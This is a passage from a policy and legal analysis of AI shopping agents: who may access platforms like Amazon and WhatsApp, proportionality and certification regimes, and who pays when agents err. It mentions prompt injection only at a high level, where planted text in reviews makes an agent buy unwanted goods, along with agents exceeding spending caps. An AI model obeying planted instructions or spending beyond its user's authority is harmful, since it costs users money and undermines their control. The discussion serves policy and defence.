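- the part of US copyright law that forbids people to get around technical locks on protected works.

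Tortious interference looks like Amazon's most natural claim, since Amazon repeatedly told Perplexity that it did not want the agent in its store. But Amazon would still have to prove the claim, and the Ninth Circuit did not say whether it could. Goldman mentions *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. As Goldman interprets the unclear facts, the brokers operated the software themselves, with some continuing help from RMG. The case therefore suggests that a software company can lose even when its customers operate the software.

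### Technical blocking

The Ninth Circuit stopped a court order against Perplexity but did not restrict Amazon's own defences. Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on the evening of 20 September, less than seven weeks after the ruling. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a popup stating that continued access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to.

Constantin reports that Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse and that Meta declined. Amazon compared agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also complained that Muse did not identify itself, that Meta had never said Muse would visit the store, and that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that it keeps passwords and payment methods in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing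 them. Both statements may be true, because a company can store a password without showing it to the language model.

The law is less clear when an agent gets around a block. The court mentioned the dispute over the user-agent string in a footnote without discussing it further. If only the user accesses the store, disguising the agent doesn't obviously make the developer liable for hacking, although it might support a claim under another law. Ropes & Gray suggest, based on *Van Buren*, that the CFAA best protects data behind a clear technical gate. They recommend bot detection, rate limits and contract terms for data that any logged-in customer can see.

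Under the August ruling, labelling its agent would not have improved Perplexity's defence to the hacking claim. A provider in the same position therefore gains nothing under the ruling from honest identification to offset the risk that identified agents are easier to exclude.

### Agents that run in the provider's cloud

Perplexity's main protection was that its agent contacted the store through the user's computer. An agent that browses from cloud computers lacks that protection, because the provider's machine contacts the store directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that agents that don't use the user's computer as a relay carry more risk.

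A cloud provider could still argue that the user accesses the store herself, using a rented computer. Goldman's post draws a comparison with *Cablevision*, in which a cable company recorded television programmes remotely for its customers. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. But that was a copyright case, and a customer who records a programme makes a much more specific choice than one who asks an agent to find a good lamp. The Ninth Circuit has not decided the question for cloud agents, but *Power Ventures* gives platforms a strong starting point.

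Law firms have already drawn the practical lesson. Wilson Sonsini advise agent companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their tools visit. That rewards one design over another, for reasons that have little to do with whether the agent is safe:

| | Agent in the user's own browser | Agent in a cloud browser |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking claim against the provider | Unlikely to succeed on facts like Comet's | Undecided, and riskier |
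| Does the provider see account pages? | Yes, if the agent sends it screenshots | Yes |
| What can a hijacked agent reach? | Possibly every site where the user is logged in | Usually only the accounts she has connected |
| What does the store see? | The customer's usual device | A data centre, which it can spot more easily |
| Where are the logins? | On the user's device | Often with the provider, where one breach could expose many people |

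Neither local nor cloud agents are clearly safer. A local agent is easier to watch and keeps passwords off the provider's computers, but it may have access to much more of a person's life. A cloud browser can isolate each task. If a company moved its agent from the cloud to the laptop on legal advice, the CFAA claim would weaken whether the move made the agent safer or more dangerous, and it might do either.

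The incentive has limits. It doesn't affect a provider that connects to a store's API with the store's permission, because that access is clearly authorised. Companies also have good commercial reasons to run agents in the cloud, where they keep working after the user shuts her laptop. And a local design doesn't protect companies from contract claims. The Ninth Circuit's reading of the statute as a law about intrusion was reasonable, and Smith wrote explicitly that the opinion does not establish a new legal regime for AI agents.

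Defeating a hacking claim under the CFAA doesn't show a shopper or a store that an agent can be trusted, because the claim turns on whether someone broke in. An agent built like Comet would have the same defence as Comet even if it obeyed every planted instruction it met, ignored its spending cap and carried on after the user told it to stop. A carefully tested cloud agent might not have that defence.

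Even if an agent's developer wins under the CFAA, the platform does not have to admit the agent. Perplexity can keep offering its Assistant to Amazon's customers, but Amazon can keep trying to stop it, and the CFAA does not require Amazon to show that the agent is unsafe or that Amazon's own agents are any safer. A shopper who wants to make a store admit her agent would need another law, such as a statutory right to delegate.

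## How can a real security objection be told from a pretext?

A law that let users send agents to any platform would still have to let platforms refuse dangerous agents. Platforms that earn money from human visitors would then have a reason to exaggerate the danger. Outsiders may not be able to tell these platforms' exaggerated objections from their honest ones.

### Who gains and who pays when an agent gets in

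Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents*, describe the financial motive for opposing agents. They define a superplatform as the main gateway to many other companies' information or services, such as Google for search or Amazon for shopping. Agents threaten superplatforms' business of selling human attention to advertisers, which brought Google $264 billion in 2024. An agent's provider could later start selling prominence to advertisers, who might move their spending there.

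Superplatforms can respond by offering their own agents or charging for their APIs, but Lin and colleagues think neither is enough. A shop's agent can't book a taxi to match a flight and a hotel, and API fees don't stop an agent that clicks through the website. They therefore expect some platforms to design pages that confuse agents but look normal to people, though they don't endorse this.

"Compelled" seems too strong, since Walmart admits Muse while Amazon blocks it, and both have their own assistants to promote. A retailer may gain more from extra orders than it loses in advertising revenue. Still, the incentive to exclude rivals makes a block weaker evidence of danger, and if a platform would block a safe rival as readily as a dangerous one, the block is no evidence at all.

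Platforms also pay for mistakes that other companies' agents make. When an agent orders the wrong groceries, the grocer handles the complaint, refunds the order and may lose the customer, while the agent's provider may pay nothing. Fraud can also leave the store with the losses and the provider with none. A provider that doesn't bear these costs has less reason to prevent the mistakes and fraud that cause them, so a store may be right to demand more testing than the provider would choose. No one seems to have published a measurement of how stores and providers share the costs.

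The tension between security and interoperability is older than shopping agents. *User in the Middle*, a 2024 guide for policymakers from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, treated the two as goals that policy can advance together. Agents make this harder because they interpret whatever they read and may act on it.

### Three principles for access

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes three principles for deciding when a platform may refuse an agent. It is written from the consumer's side, and Kolt and Lazar, who co-wrote it, also wrote the paper on agent advocates.

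The first principle is delegation. If a user is entitled to use a service, there should be a strong presumption against blocking an authenticated agent that uses it on her behalf. The agent needs no entitlement of its own because it exercises hers. The presumption covers only what she authorised, so an agent that also collects training data for its provider loses this protection.

Platforms should disclose which agents they admit, what they block and why. Agents, in turn, should identify themselves and the people they act for. But where a person could browse anonymously, an agent would only have to show that someone had authorised it.

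Under the third principle, proportional restriction, a platform may restrict agents only to address concrete risks. Evidence of a risk can come from incidents and audits, or from safety tests that show a credible way for harm to happen. The restriction must then pass a three-part test:

1. It is suited to its stated aim.
2. No less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim.
3. Its costs do not outweigh its benefits.

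Pattison and colleagues accept server load, fraud, safety and other people's privacy as possible grounds for an objection, but not keeping users locked in, protecting a competitive position or speculation about what might go wrong.

Usefully, this test doesn't require knowing a company's motives. A spending cap may be justified even if the platform also profits from it, and a sincere security team can write a rule that is far too broad. The table applies the test to four rules a grocer might adopt.

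| Rule | Is it suited to the aim? | Is there a milder measure? | Is it worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all outside agents | Partly, since disguised agents may still get in | Usually, such as read-only access, a spending cap or a ban on one faulty agent | Rarely, except for a short time during an attack that the grocer can't trace |
| Rate limit | Yes, if load or rapid repeat orders are the problem | Perhaps a looser limit outside busy hours | Usually, unless it makes price comparison impractical |
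| User confirms every payment | Only if users read the prompts | A hard cap, with confirmation above a set sum | Yes for a $5,000 transfer, but doubtful for a $60 order |
| Hijacking test that the grocer's own assistant skips | Doubtful, if both read the same reviews | The same test for both | Only if the grocer can show that its assistant carries less risk |

The second part of the test is the hardest to apply to a total ban. A store with only a website can control agents only crudely, so a ban may be the mildest measure available. But the store decides whether to build an API with narrower permissions. If assessors considered only the tools a platform already has, the platform could justify a ban by never building better ones. Assessors should also ask how much a milder measure would cost, since Amazon could afford one much more easily than a small shop could.

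The grocer may have reason to exempt its own assistant from the rule because it can monitor that assistant more closely, but it should let an outside agent satisfy the rule with equivalent safeguards.

### Is an agent like a browser?

Pattison and colleagues compare choosing an agent to choosing a browser. They argue that a site shouldn't make access depend on a visitor's choice of browser, and that an agent is another tool for using the site. They add that the law has long protected screen readers and ad blockers, which also change how a user receives a page.

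The comparison with a browser works well for an agent that reads a page aloud or fills in a form, but less well for one that chooses what to buy, because an ordinary browser doesn't pick a brand or obey instructions hidden in a product review. The Ninth Circuit also called Perplexity's agent a tool, but it was not deciding whether Amazon had to give the agent access.

Pattison and colleagues also have to explain why a platform may stop a customer from lending her account to a friend but not to an agent. They answer that the friend might otherwise have paid for access, while an agent would never be a customer. That is true of the software, but its provider can still benefit, as Meta would from its planned cut of Muse's transactions. These differences justify checks on hijacking and loyalty, but not the exclusion of every agent.

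### Lost advertising and extra traffic

Losing advertising revenue is a cost to a platform, but it isn't a security risk. Pattison and colleagues think it may not be a legitimate reason for blocking agents, because users are already allowed to run ad blockers. However, users' right to run an ad blocker doesn't oblige sites to serve them, and some sites refuse.

Agents have probably cost shops little advertising revenue so far. If that revenue fell in proportion to agents' 0.4% share of transactions, a shop would lose $4 of every $1,000 it earns from advertising. Agents that compare prices without buying would add to the loss, and it will grow if agents become popular. Shops may recover some of the money by selling the positions on a page that agents favour, though this would steer agents against their users' interests.

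Pattison and colleagues suggest that sites could license their content or charge agents a small amount for each visit. They find the complaint about lost advertising hollow when it comes from large platforms, which publishers accuse of reusing their work without sending them readers. A small site that depends on advertising has a better case, and they would allow it to restrict agents because of cost if its revenue fell before other sources of income could develop. That exception is sensible, but a large platform could try to use it by describing lost profit as a cost. Platforms that want compensation should ask for it openly, as Yelp does, so that others can judge whether the price is reasonable.

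Server load is a more direct harm. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query may generate 20 times the traffic of a human. If that ratio held for shopping and agents made 0.4% of purchases, they would account for about 7% of page requests. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court stopped an auction-comparison company's crawler that produced a smaller share, about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic.

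The figure of 20 is anecdotal, though, and most AI traffic comes from crawlers that collect training data. According to data from the internet company Cloudflare, which Pattison and colleagues cite, these crawlers produced up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents in 2025. Blocking agents would have done little to help sites that were struggling with crawlers. A site that does have a problem with agents can limit their requests or charge for them.

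### Spaces meant for people

In March 2026 an AI agent called TomWikiAssist, built on Anthropic's Claude, began editing and writing Wikipedia articles. Volunteers noticed, the agent identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. One such agent is a small nuisance, but hundreds could overwhelm the volunteers who check edits.

Pattison and colleagues regard the ban as compatible with their principles. They also allow support groups and similar forums to exclude agents, but treat this as an exception that needs concrete justification. Requiring evidence of harm is unsuitable for such groups, since a bereavement group doesn't have to wait for an agent to hurt someone before deciding that its members should talk to people.

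The delegation principle may offer a better answer. Membership of a group meant for humans entitles a person only to take part herself, so she has no right that she could delegate to an agent. A grocer can't make that argument about buying coffee, because a customer can send someone else to buy it. A platform that fills a space with its own AI would also find it hard to argue that the space is for humans.

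### Who should have to prove what?

A strong presumption of access puts the burden of proof on the platform. This is reasonable because the platform knows its own systems, and a user or small provider could hardly prove that a secret risk assessment was wrong. The platform also doesn't have to wait for a theft before objecting, because Pattison and colleagues accept test results as evidence.

But the provider knows much more about the agent than the platform does. Lin and colleagues point out that a platform can't see the internal workings of another company's agent. If the platform alone had to prove the danger, a provider could make its agent harder to exclude by publishing nothing about it.

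Dividing the burden of proof would be fairer. The provider would show who operates the agent, how users authorise it and how it performed in relevant tests. The platform would then have to justify refusing it. In an emergency, the platform could block the agent first and produce its evidence soon afterwards.

US law does not generally work this way. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court affirmed that companies have no general duty to help their competitors, so Pattison and colleagues call for new legislation. European competition law has given regulators a stronger legal basis to act in a dispute over WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service.

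### Meta and rival assistants on WhatsApp

The assistants in this dispute differ from the grocery agent in that a user messages them on WhatsApp as she would a friend, and they don't operate her WhatsApp account. Some do act for her in other services. For example, Poke, made by the Californian start-up Interaction, connects to her email and calendar and can reschedule meetings or book travel.

These companies reach users through the WhatsApp Business API, which Meta had encouraged AI developers to use. The order by Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2025), describes how Meta's terms changed. At first, Meta charged for chatbot conversations. Elcano, the Spanish company behind the assistant Luzia, reported that its payments rose from about $5,000 a month to more than $1 million in just over a year. In November 2024, Meta made service messages free, including those from AI assistants. It added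 its own assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in March 2025.

On 15 October 2025 Meta banned AI providers from the API if AI was the main service they offered, "as determined by Meta in its sole discretion". The ban applied to new providers immediately and to existing ones from 15 January 2026. A restaurant could still use AI to take orders, and Meta AI remained available.

Meta's main reason was technical. A spokesperson said chatbots had strained systems not designed for them, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). Meta also denied that the API was an important way for assistants to reach people, saying people could find them in app stores and on websites. It added that a court in Brazil had dismissed the same issue, as PYMNTS's *EU Tells Meta to Allow Room for Rival AI Assistants* reports.

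Removing chatbots would reduce load on the API, so the ban could pass the first part of the proportionality test. It does much worse on the second, because Meta could have limited the number of messages or charged for them, as it had before. AGCM found that OpenAI had offered to contribute to the infrastructure costs and that Elcano had asked for exemptions for some types of message, both without success. The ban also depended on what a company's service was for rather than how many messages it sent, so a travel company's busy chatbot could stay while a small general assistant had to leave.

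The exemption for Meta AI is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the objection is a pretext. Meta AI is built into the app and may not put the same load on the business API. That could explain different technical rules, but it wouldn't explain why Meta refused to discuss cheaper solutions for its rivals.

It is less clear whether rivals needed WhatsApp. Luzia's monthly users fell by 50–60% when Elcano tried to move them from WhatsApp to its own app in 2024. OpenAI told the Italian authority that almost everyone who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp used it nowhere else. But both companies wanted the authority to intervene, and Gemini, Grok and Claude had succeeded without being on WhatsApp. Elcano replied that small companies have fewer other ways to reach people, which seems right for Luzia and Poke but less so for OpenAI.

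### What the regulators ordered

In December 2025, the Italian Competition Authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms as an interim measure, which protects competition while an investigation continues. According to its *A576* (2025), Meta's conduct appeared to be an abuse of a dominant position and risked serious and irreparable harm.

The European Commission opened its own case on 4 December, covering the European Economic Area except Italy. It sent Meta formal objections on 9 February 2026, as PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout* (2026) reports. In March Meta readmitted rival assistants for a fee.

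On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before the ban. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the fee as equivalent in practice to the earlier ban. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said Meta had given "no convincing justification" for its changes. Ribera's *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) states that the order lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest. The Commission had last imposed interim measures in 2019.

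Meta said it would appeal, complaining that the order let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, subsidised by the European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This objection has some merit. If rival assistants impose real costs, a proportionate rule would let Meta recover them, and OpenAI had offered to contribute. But the Commission was restoring the old terms only for the duration of the case. Ribera called the fee unsustainable for competitors but gave no figures, so her remarks don't show how far it exceeded Meta's costs.

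The Commission published the full decision on 20 October. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, it rejected Meta's arguments that technical pressures justified the exclusion and that the fees restored meaningful access. The main investigation is still open, and no court seems to have ruled on an appeal. It is also unclear how fully Meta has complied. After the deadline passed, the law firm Steptoe noted in *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* that nobody had publicly confirmed whether access had been restored. The regulators' findings are provisional, so the case does not yet establish that Meta broke the law or invented its technical problem.

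### Signs of a pretext

Outsiders rarely see a company's internal discussions, but they can see its rules and how it applies them. Unequal treatment is probably the most useful sign of a pretext, as when a platform exempts its own assistant or a partner's agent from tests it requires of a rival's agent. A difference in risk could justify the exemption, and the platform can document that difference.

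A genuine security objection usually identifies a fault that someone could fix. The platform can then state what the provider must change, who will check it and how long the decision will take. Meta's WhatsApp terms gave providers no such way to gain approval, and let Meta decide what counted as a banned service. eBay's policy is better in this respect because agents can get prior permission, but this helps only if companies without a commercial deal can get it too. A fee they can't afford can exclude them even when the rules allow them to apply.

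Secret blocking is another warning sign. If a platform slows an agent down or feeds it confusing pages, the user may blame the agent and switch to the platform's own. Pattison and colleagues suggest that the Federal Trade Commission could treat such blocking as deception when a platform presents its service as open. Platforms have to hide some details of fraud detection from criminals, but they can still tell a user that they have blocked her agent and give the general reason.

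Missing evidence counts against a platform more as time passes. A store may have none when a new agent arrives, but after months of blocking the agent, the store should have logs, complaints or test results. The evidence must also concern the risk the rule is meant to address. Amazon's evidence against Comet was weak partly because so little of it concerned shopping.

Some changes make little sense except as a way to exclude rivals. Pattison and colleagues cite the medical company C.R. Bard, which redesigned its biopsy gun so that other companies' needles no longer fitted. The redesign counted as anti-competitive because it achieved nothing else. A website redesign that breaks outside agents without helping customers or security would deserve the same suspicion.

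Amazon's block on Muse shows how these signs can conflict. Amazon blocked the agent openly and complained that it did not identify itself, which Meta could fix. But Jassy also set the condition of the right "value exchange", which suggests that fixing this might not be enough. If Muse began to identify itself and passed a published security test, Amazon's response would reveal more about its motives than its statements have so far.

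Meta's positions are hard to reconcile. It excluded other companies' assistants from WhatsApp, then declined Amazon's request to keep Meta's agent, Muse, out of Amazon's store. The cases differ because the excluded assistants used an interface that Meta provides, while Muse visits a public shop. But Meta should still have to explain why WhatsApp may refuse other companies' assistants if Amazon may not refuse Muse.

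## Is conditional access better than a platform veto or open access?

Under conditional access, a platform must admit any agent that meets a published standard and may refuse any that falls short. American platforms mostly have a veto today. Under open access, an agent needs only the user's permission. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, compare the three in an economic model, calling them certified delegation, platform control and user control.

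### Investment before bargaining

The model has a user, an agent provider and a platform. Each invests in making delegated errands work before it knows what terms the others will accept. At the grocer, for example, the user sets up her lists and preferences, the provider adapts its agent to the grocer's pages and builds in controls, and the grocer spends on logins, fraud prevention and capacity. Much of this investment would be worthless elsewhere. The three then bargain over the value they have created.

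In the baseline simulation, that value is 10 × *u*⁰·² × *i*⁰·³ × *p*⁰·²⁵, where *u*, *i* and *p* are the user's, provider's and platform's investments. Because the terms multiply, each investment is worth more when the others are larger. A 10% increase in the provider's investment raises the value by about 3%. The provider's cost is 0.6*i*², so doubling its investment quadruples its cost.

The model splits the value using the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join. A party's share therefore depends on what it could achieve if another party left.

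If the platform has a veto, the user and the provider can achieve nothing without its consent. A provider that has spent a year adapting its agent to the grocer's site has to accept whatever commission the grocer demands, because the grocer can otherwise block the agent. Economists call this hold-up. Providers that expect hold-up will invest less from the start. Their fear is reasonable, since Elcano built its assistant Luzia on WhatsApp and Meta later banned such services.

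Open access protects the provider's investment, because the agent keeps working even if talks with the platform fail. But some of the harm an agent causes falls on the platform and on other people. In the model, the provider gains only a third of any reduction in that harm and pays the whole cost of achieving it, so it stops investing in safety too early. Conditional access is meant to protect the provider's investment and also correct this underinvestment in safety, by giving the provider secure access only after it has reduced the risk.

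### Where to set the ceiling

In the model, expected harm is *K* = 0.15/(1 + 2*i*), where *i* is the provider's investment. It falls from 0.15 with no investment to 0.05 when *i* = 1. A regulator or certifier announces a ceiling for *K*. An agent at or below the ceiling gains protected access, and the platform can still refuse an agent above it.

Rearranging the formula shows that a provider needs to invest (0.15/ceiling − 1)/2. A ceiling of 0.0305 requires an investment of (4.92 − 1)/2, or about 1.96, and a ceiling of 0.015 requires (10 − 1)/2, or 4.5.

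Zhang and Xu compare each regime with an ideal in which all three parties invest whatever is best for them jointly. Total welfare, meaning the value created minus harm and investment costs, falls short of the ideal by 19.5% under the veto and 17.5% under open access. With certification at a ceiling of 0.0305, it falls short by 9.5%. Certification does better than both alternatives for any ceiling between 0.022 and 0.047.

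| Risk ceiling | Investment needed | Cost to the provider | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.047 | 1.10 | 0.72 | About the same as open access |
| 0.0305 | 1.96 | 2.30 | Highest welfare, if the provider takes part |
| 0.022 | 2.91 | 5.08 | No better than open access, even if the provider takes part |
| 0.015 | 4.50 | 12.15 | Not worth meeting, so the platform keeps its veto |

Halving the ceiling from about 0.03 to 0.015 multiplies the provider's cost by five, to 12.15, which is more than the total welfare of all three parties in the ideal case (10.90). No provider would accept that cost, so every agent would stay uncertified and the platform could refuse them all. The rules would work as a ban in practice, even though any agent that passed would still be entitled to access.

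An overly strict standard can have this effect well before the cost becomes absurd. Even the ceiling of 0.0305 requires more investment than the provider would choose to make in return for access. Zhang and Xu therefore suggest extra help, such as lower access fees or subsidies for safety work. Without it, a regulator would have to choose a looser ceiling within the band or risk having no certified agents.

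### How far to trust the numbers

Zhang and Xu chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any real platform. In all 14 variations they ran, the provider invested less under the veto than under open access, and certification did best in 13 of them. But every version shares the same basic structure, which has some weaknesses that matter here.

The most serious problem is that *i* stands for both capability and safety. By the formula, harm under open access lowers total welfare by about 0.0475, or half a percent, so eliminating it would gain almost nothing. Yet certification raises welfare by nearly 10% compared with open access, mostly because it pushes the provider's investment from 1.08 to 1.96, which also makes the agent more useful. In a scenario loosely based on Amazon and Perplexity, with an arbitrary dollar scale, higher investment contributes $3.73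 billion to the gain and lower risk contributes $0.05 billion.

A real safety standard might require logs, attack tests and revocation controls that don't make an agent better at shopping. The provider would then pay for these without creating the extra value, and certification could lose its advantage over open access. When Zhang and Xu assumed that only 15% of investment under open access went towards safety, and raised the baseline risk, the veto beat open access in about 46% of the combinations they tested. That comparison didn't include certification.

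The model also omits a platform's main commercial worry, that losing revenue to agents would weaken its incentive to invest. In the model, open access reduces the platform's share of the value but not its incentive to invest, because the user and provider's fallback doesn't depend on the platform's spending. A real store that lost advertising revenue to agents might spend less on its website, which the agents also use. The baseline parameters also include no certification fee or cost of running the certifier. If those costs exceeded 8% of ideal welfare, open access would be better than conditional access.

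The numbers therefore can't show that certification is the best regime. The reasoning about incentives is more useful. Providers underinvest if a platform can exclude them at will, and they neglect harms that fall on other people. Certification can address both problems, but only if providers can afford to meet the standard and the certifier measures risk reasonably well.

### A biased, mistaken or slow certifier

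Measurement error makes any standard stricter. If the certifier's risk estimates have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.005, a provider has to get its true risk down to about 0.022 to be 95% sure of passing a ceiling of 0.0305. That raises the investment it needs from 1.96 to about 2.9 and more than doubles the cost. More accurate tests would reduce this extra cost.

The two kinds of mistake also need different remedies. If a dangerous agent passes, someone has to notice its failures and suspend it, while a safe agent that is rejected needs an appeal or a second test. Under open access, an assessor's mistake would only produce a misleading label, but under conditional access it can let in a dangerous agent or keep out a safe one.

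A certifier that favours the platform can choose a ceiling of 0.015, or make the tests so opaque and expensive that they have the same effect. One that wants providers' business can set the ceiling above 0.047, where certification adds nothing to open access. A certifier could also apply a reasonable published standard unevenly, approving partners quickly and asking rivals for more evidence. Zhang and Xu would guard against this with published standards, recorded reasons for refusal and a right of appeal. They prefer independent certifiers under public oversight when the platform competes with the agents, though their model does not prove that this works better.

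The model doesn't include time, so it can't show the effects of delay. In practice, an agent waiting for certification is in the same position as one that failed. If an assessment takes six months and the provider replaces its AI model every six months, the certificate always covers a product that users no longer have. A slow certifier may also leave a dangerous agent in place, which is another reason to let platforms block agents first in an emergency.

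### Open access with liability afterwards

The main alternative to certification is to admit every agent that a user has authorised and make the responsible party pay for any harm. No one has to wait for approval, and no certifier can favour an incumbent. Liability also gives providers a continuing reason to improve, because a provider that pays for every loss gains from each one it prevents. Under certification, a provider in the model does only the minimum needed to pass.

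Zhang and Xu accept that liability could make providers take account of harm to others, but their open-access regime doesn't include liability. They therefore tested certification against a weak version of open access, its main rival.

Whether the stronger version would work depends on who pays. Chargeflow (2026), which sells tools for payment disputes, reports that as of November no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK was written for purchases by agents, so courts and banks have to apply older rules.

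### Who pays in the United States?

Users usually have to honour an order their AI agent places. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted, recognises contracts made by software even when no person reviewed them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that an agent can probably bind its user to such a contract.

UETA's exception for errors seems narrower than the Future of Privacy Forum and Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) imply. Both suggest that a user can undo an agent's purchase if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. But Minnesota's version of the statute (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *325L.10 Effect of Change or Error*) covers an error that an individual makes "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". That would include a shopper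 who types 12 instead of 1 into a store's automated checkout, but probably not one whose own agent misreads 1 as 12.

Her next hope is the bank. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E, which cover debit cards and bank transfers, a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer is limited to $50 if she reports it within two days and $500 if she reports it within 60. The bank has to prove that she authorised the transfer. However, the official interpretation in the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* makes her fully liable if she gave someone her card details and that person exceeded the authority she granted. This lasts until she tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator.)

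Lawyers disagree about what this means for agents. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) treats a payment as presumptively authorised if the customer gave the agent her credentials, even if the payment exceeded her instructions. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns banks that agents could dramatically increase their liability under the same law. Goodwin's reading seems right for ordinary mistakes. If the agent is just a tool, the customer bears the loss because she made the payment herself. She also bears it if the provider made the payment, because she had given the provider her card details.

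Hijacking is harder to classify. The payment looks unauthorised because the attacker has no authority and the customer gave them nothing, but the attacker may never have had her card details and may only have tricked an agent that did. The credit-card rule fits better. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* counts a transaction as unauthorised if someone obtained the card by fraud "or otherwise initiated the transaction" by fraud, which limits the customer's liability to $50. But if her own agent exceeds its authority, the credit-card rule is as harsh as the debit-card rule.

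The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a banking trade group, describes how compromised agents are treated as an open question for both kinds of card. It also notes that card networks voluntarily offer more protection than the law requires, including no liability for unauthorised payments. Newer payment methods, such as those using stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency), may not offer this protection. An agent looking for the lowest fee could therefore choose a payment method that leaves its user unprotected.

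The store may bear the loss while a dispute continues, as Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* notes, because it can be hard to prove afterwards what the user authorised. The agent's provider is often the hardest party to hold liable, since its terms may disclaim responsibility for purchases and arbitration clauses can prevent customers from suing as a group. Participants at the banking group's 2025 symposium doubted that many people would pursue small claims. The company best placed to prevent the mistake can therefore end up paying the least under the current rules.

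### What the EU directive adds

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. It treats software as a product, even when it runs in the cloud, and AI providers as manufacturers. A security weakness can be a defect, and warning users doesn't excuse a defect. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

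The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data, which limits how far those rules help with hijacked agents. It excludes privacy violations and pure economic loss. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) gives the example of money lost only through a payment error. A family whose agent deletes the only copy of their photos could claim the cost of restoring them, but a customer whose agent buys $40 of unwanted vitamins could not recover the money under the directive. She may have a claim under other laws, which the directive leaves in place.

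| What goes wrong | US debit card | US credit card | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent buys the wrong coffee | The user probably pays | The user probably pays, unless the shop is at fault | Not covered |
| The agent spends $140 instead of $120 | The user probably pays | The user probably pays | Not covered |
| Planted text makes the agent buy vitamins | Unsettled | The user has a good case for the $50 limit | Not covered |
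| The agent deletes family photos | Not a payment | Not a payment | The provider pays if the agent was defective |

The directive also doesn't help companies bring claims, as Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* explains, so a grocer can't use it to recover the cost of refunds.

The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing it into national law, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) says that a substantial update may bring an older product under the new rules. Since providers update their agents often, many existing agents could soon be covered.

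### Why liability needs help

A legislature could give providers more responsibility than they have now. Zhang and Xu propose holding them responsible for actions the user did not authorise, failures to respect revocation and missing records. Platforms would be responsible for arbitrary exclusion, and certifiers for grossly negligent reviews. This is sensible because each party would be responsible for what it can control.

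Small losses would still be a problem. In the earlier illustration, 180,000 of an agent's 10 million users suffered a hijacking each year. If each lost $40, they would lose $7.2 million in total, but few would sue over $40 and some wouldn't notice the loss. If one victim in ten recovered the money, the provider would pay $720,000 and would have little reason to spend more than that to prevent the attacks. A test before access doesn't depend on victims coming forward. Compensation also can't undo a leak of medical records.

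Liability works better for large losses that leave a clear trail, such as a $5,000 transfer to the wrong person, if the company responsible can pay. It may also be enough for agents that only read public prices, since they can do little harm. For agents that enter accounts and spend money, testing and liability work better together. Testing can catch dangers that few people would sue over, and liability gives the provider a reason to do more than the test requires.

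### Insurance and bonds

Zhang and Xu suggest that high-risk providers might need insurance or a bond before certification. A bond is money the provider sets aside and loses if it breaks the rules or fails to compensate users. The bond could pay for small refunds without a lawsuit, as long as someone other than the provider decides the claims.

The size of the bond should depend on how many people use the agent and what it can do. A flat requirement of $7.2 million would be trivial for Meta and could keep a start-up out, which would repeat the problem of the over-strict ceiling. At the same illustrative rates, expected losses are 72 cents per user per year, so a provider with 10,000 users would need a bond of $7,200.

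Losses in a bad week could be well above that average. If one planted text hijacked half of those 10,000 agents, losses of $40 each would total $200,000. Insurance can cover such a loss by pooling risk across many providers, and insurers can charge lower premiums for safer agents. But attacks that work on one company's agent often work on others, so many insured providers could make claims at once. Insurers also have very little past data for pricing the risk. They may set low coverage limits or exclude prompt injection, so a requirement to hold insurance should specify which losses the policy must cover.

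## What happens when the platform certifies its rivals' agents?

The European Union is about to try conditional access on phones, with a platform company running the certification. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to let rival AI assistants use the parts of Android that Google's own assistant, Gemini, relies on. For five of the most sensitive functions, Google may first require a rival to be certified under a scheme that Google designs. The platform here is the phone's operating system, and an assistant that acts across a user's apps is a third-party agent.

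### What Article 6(7) requires

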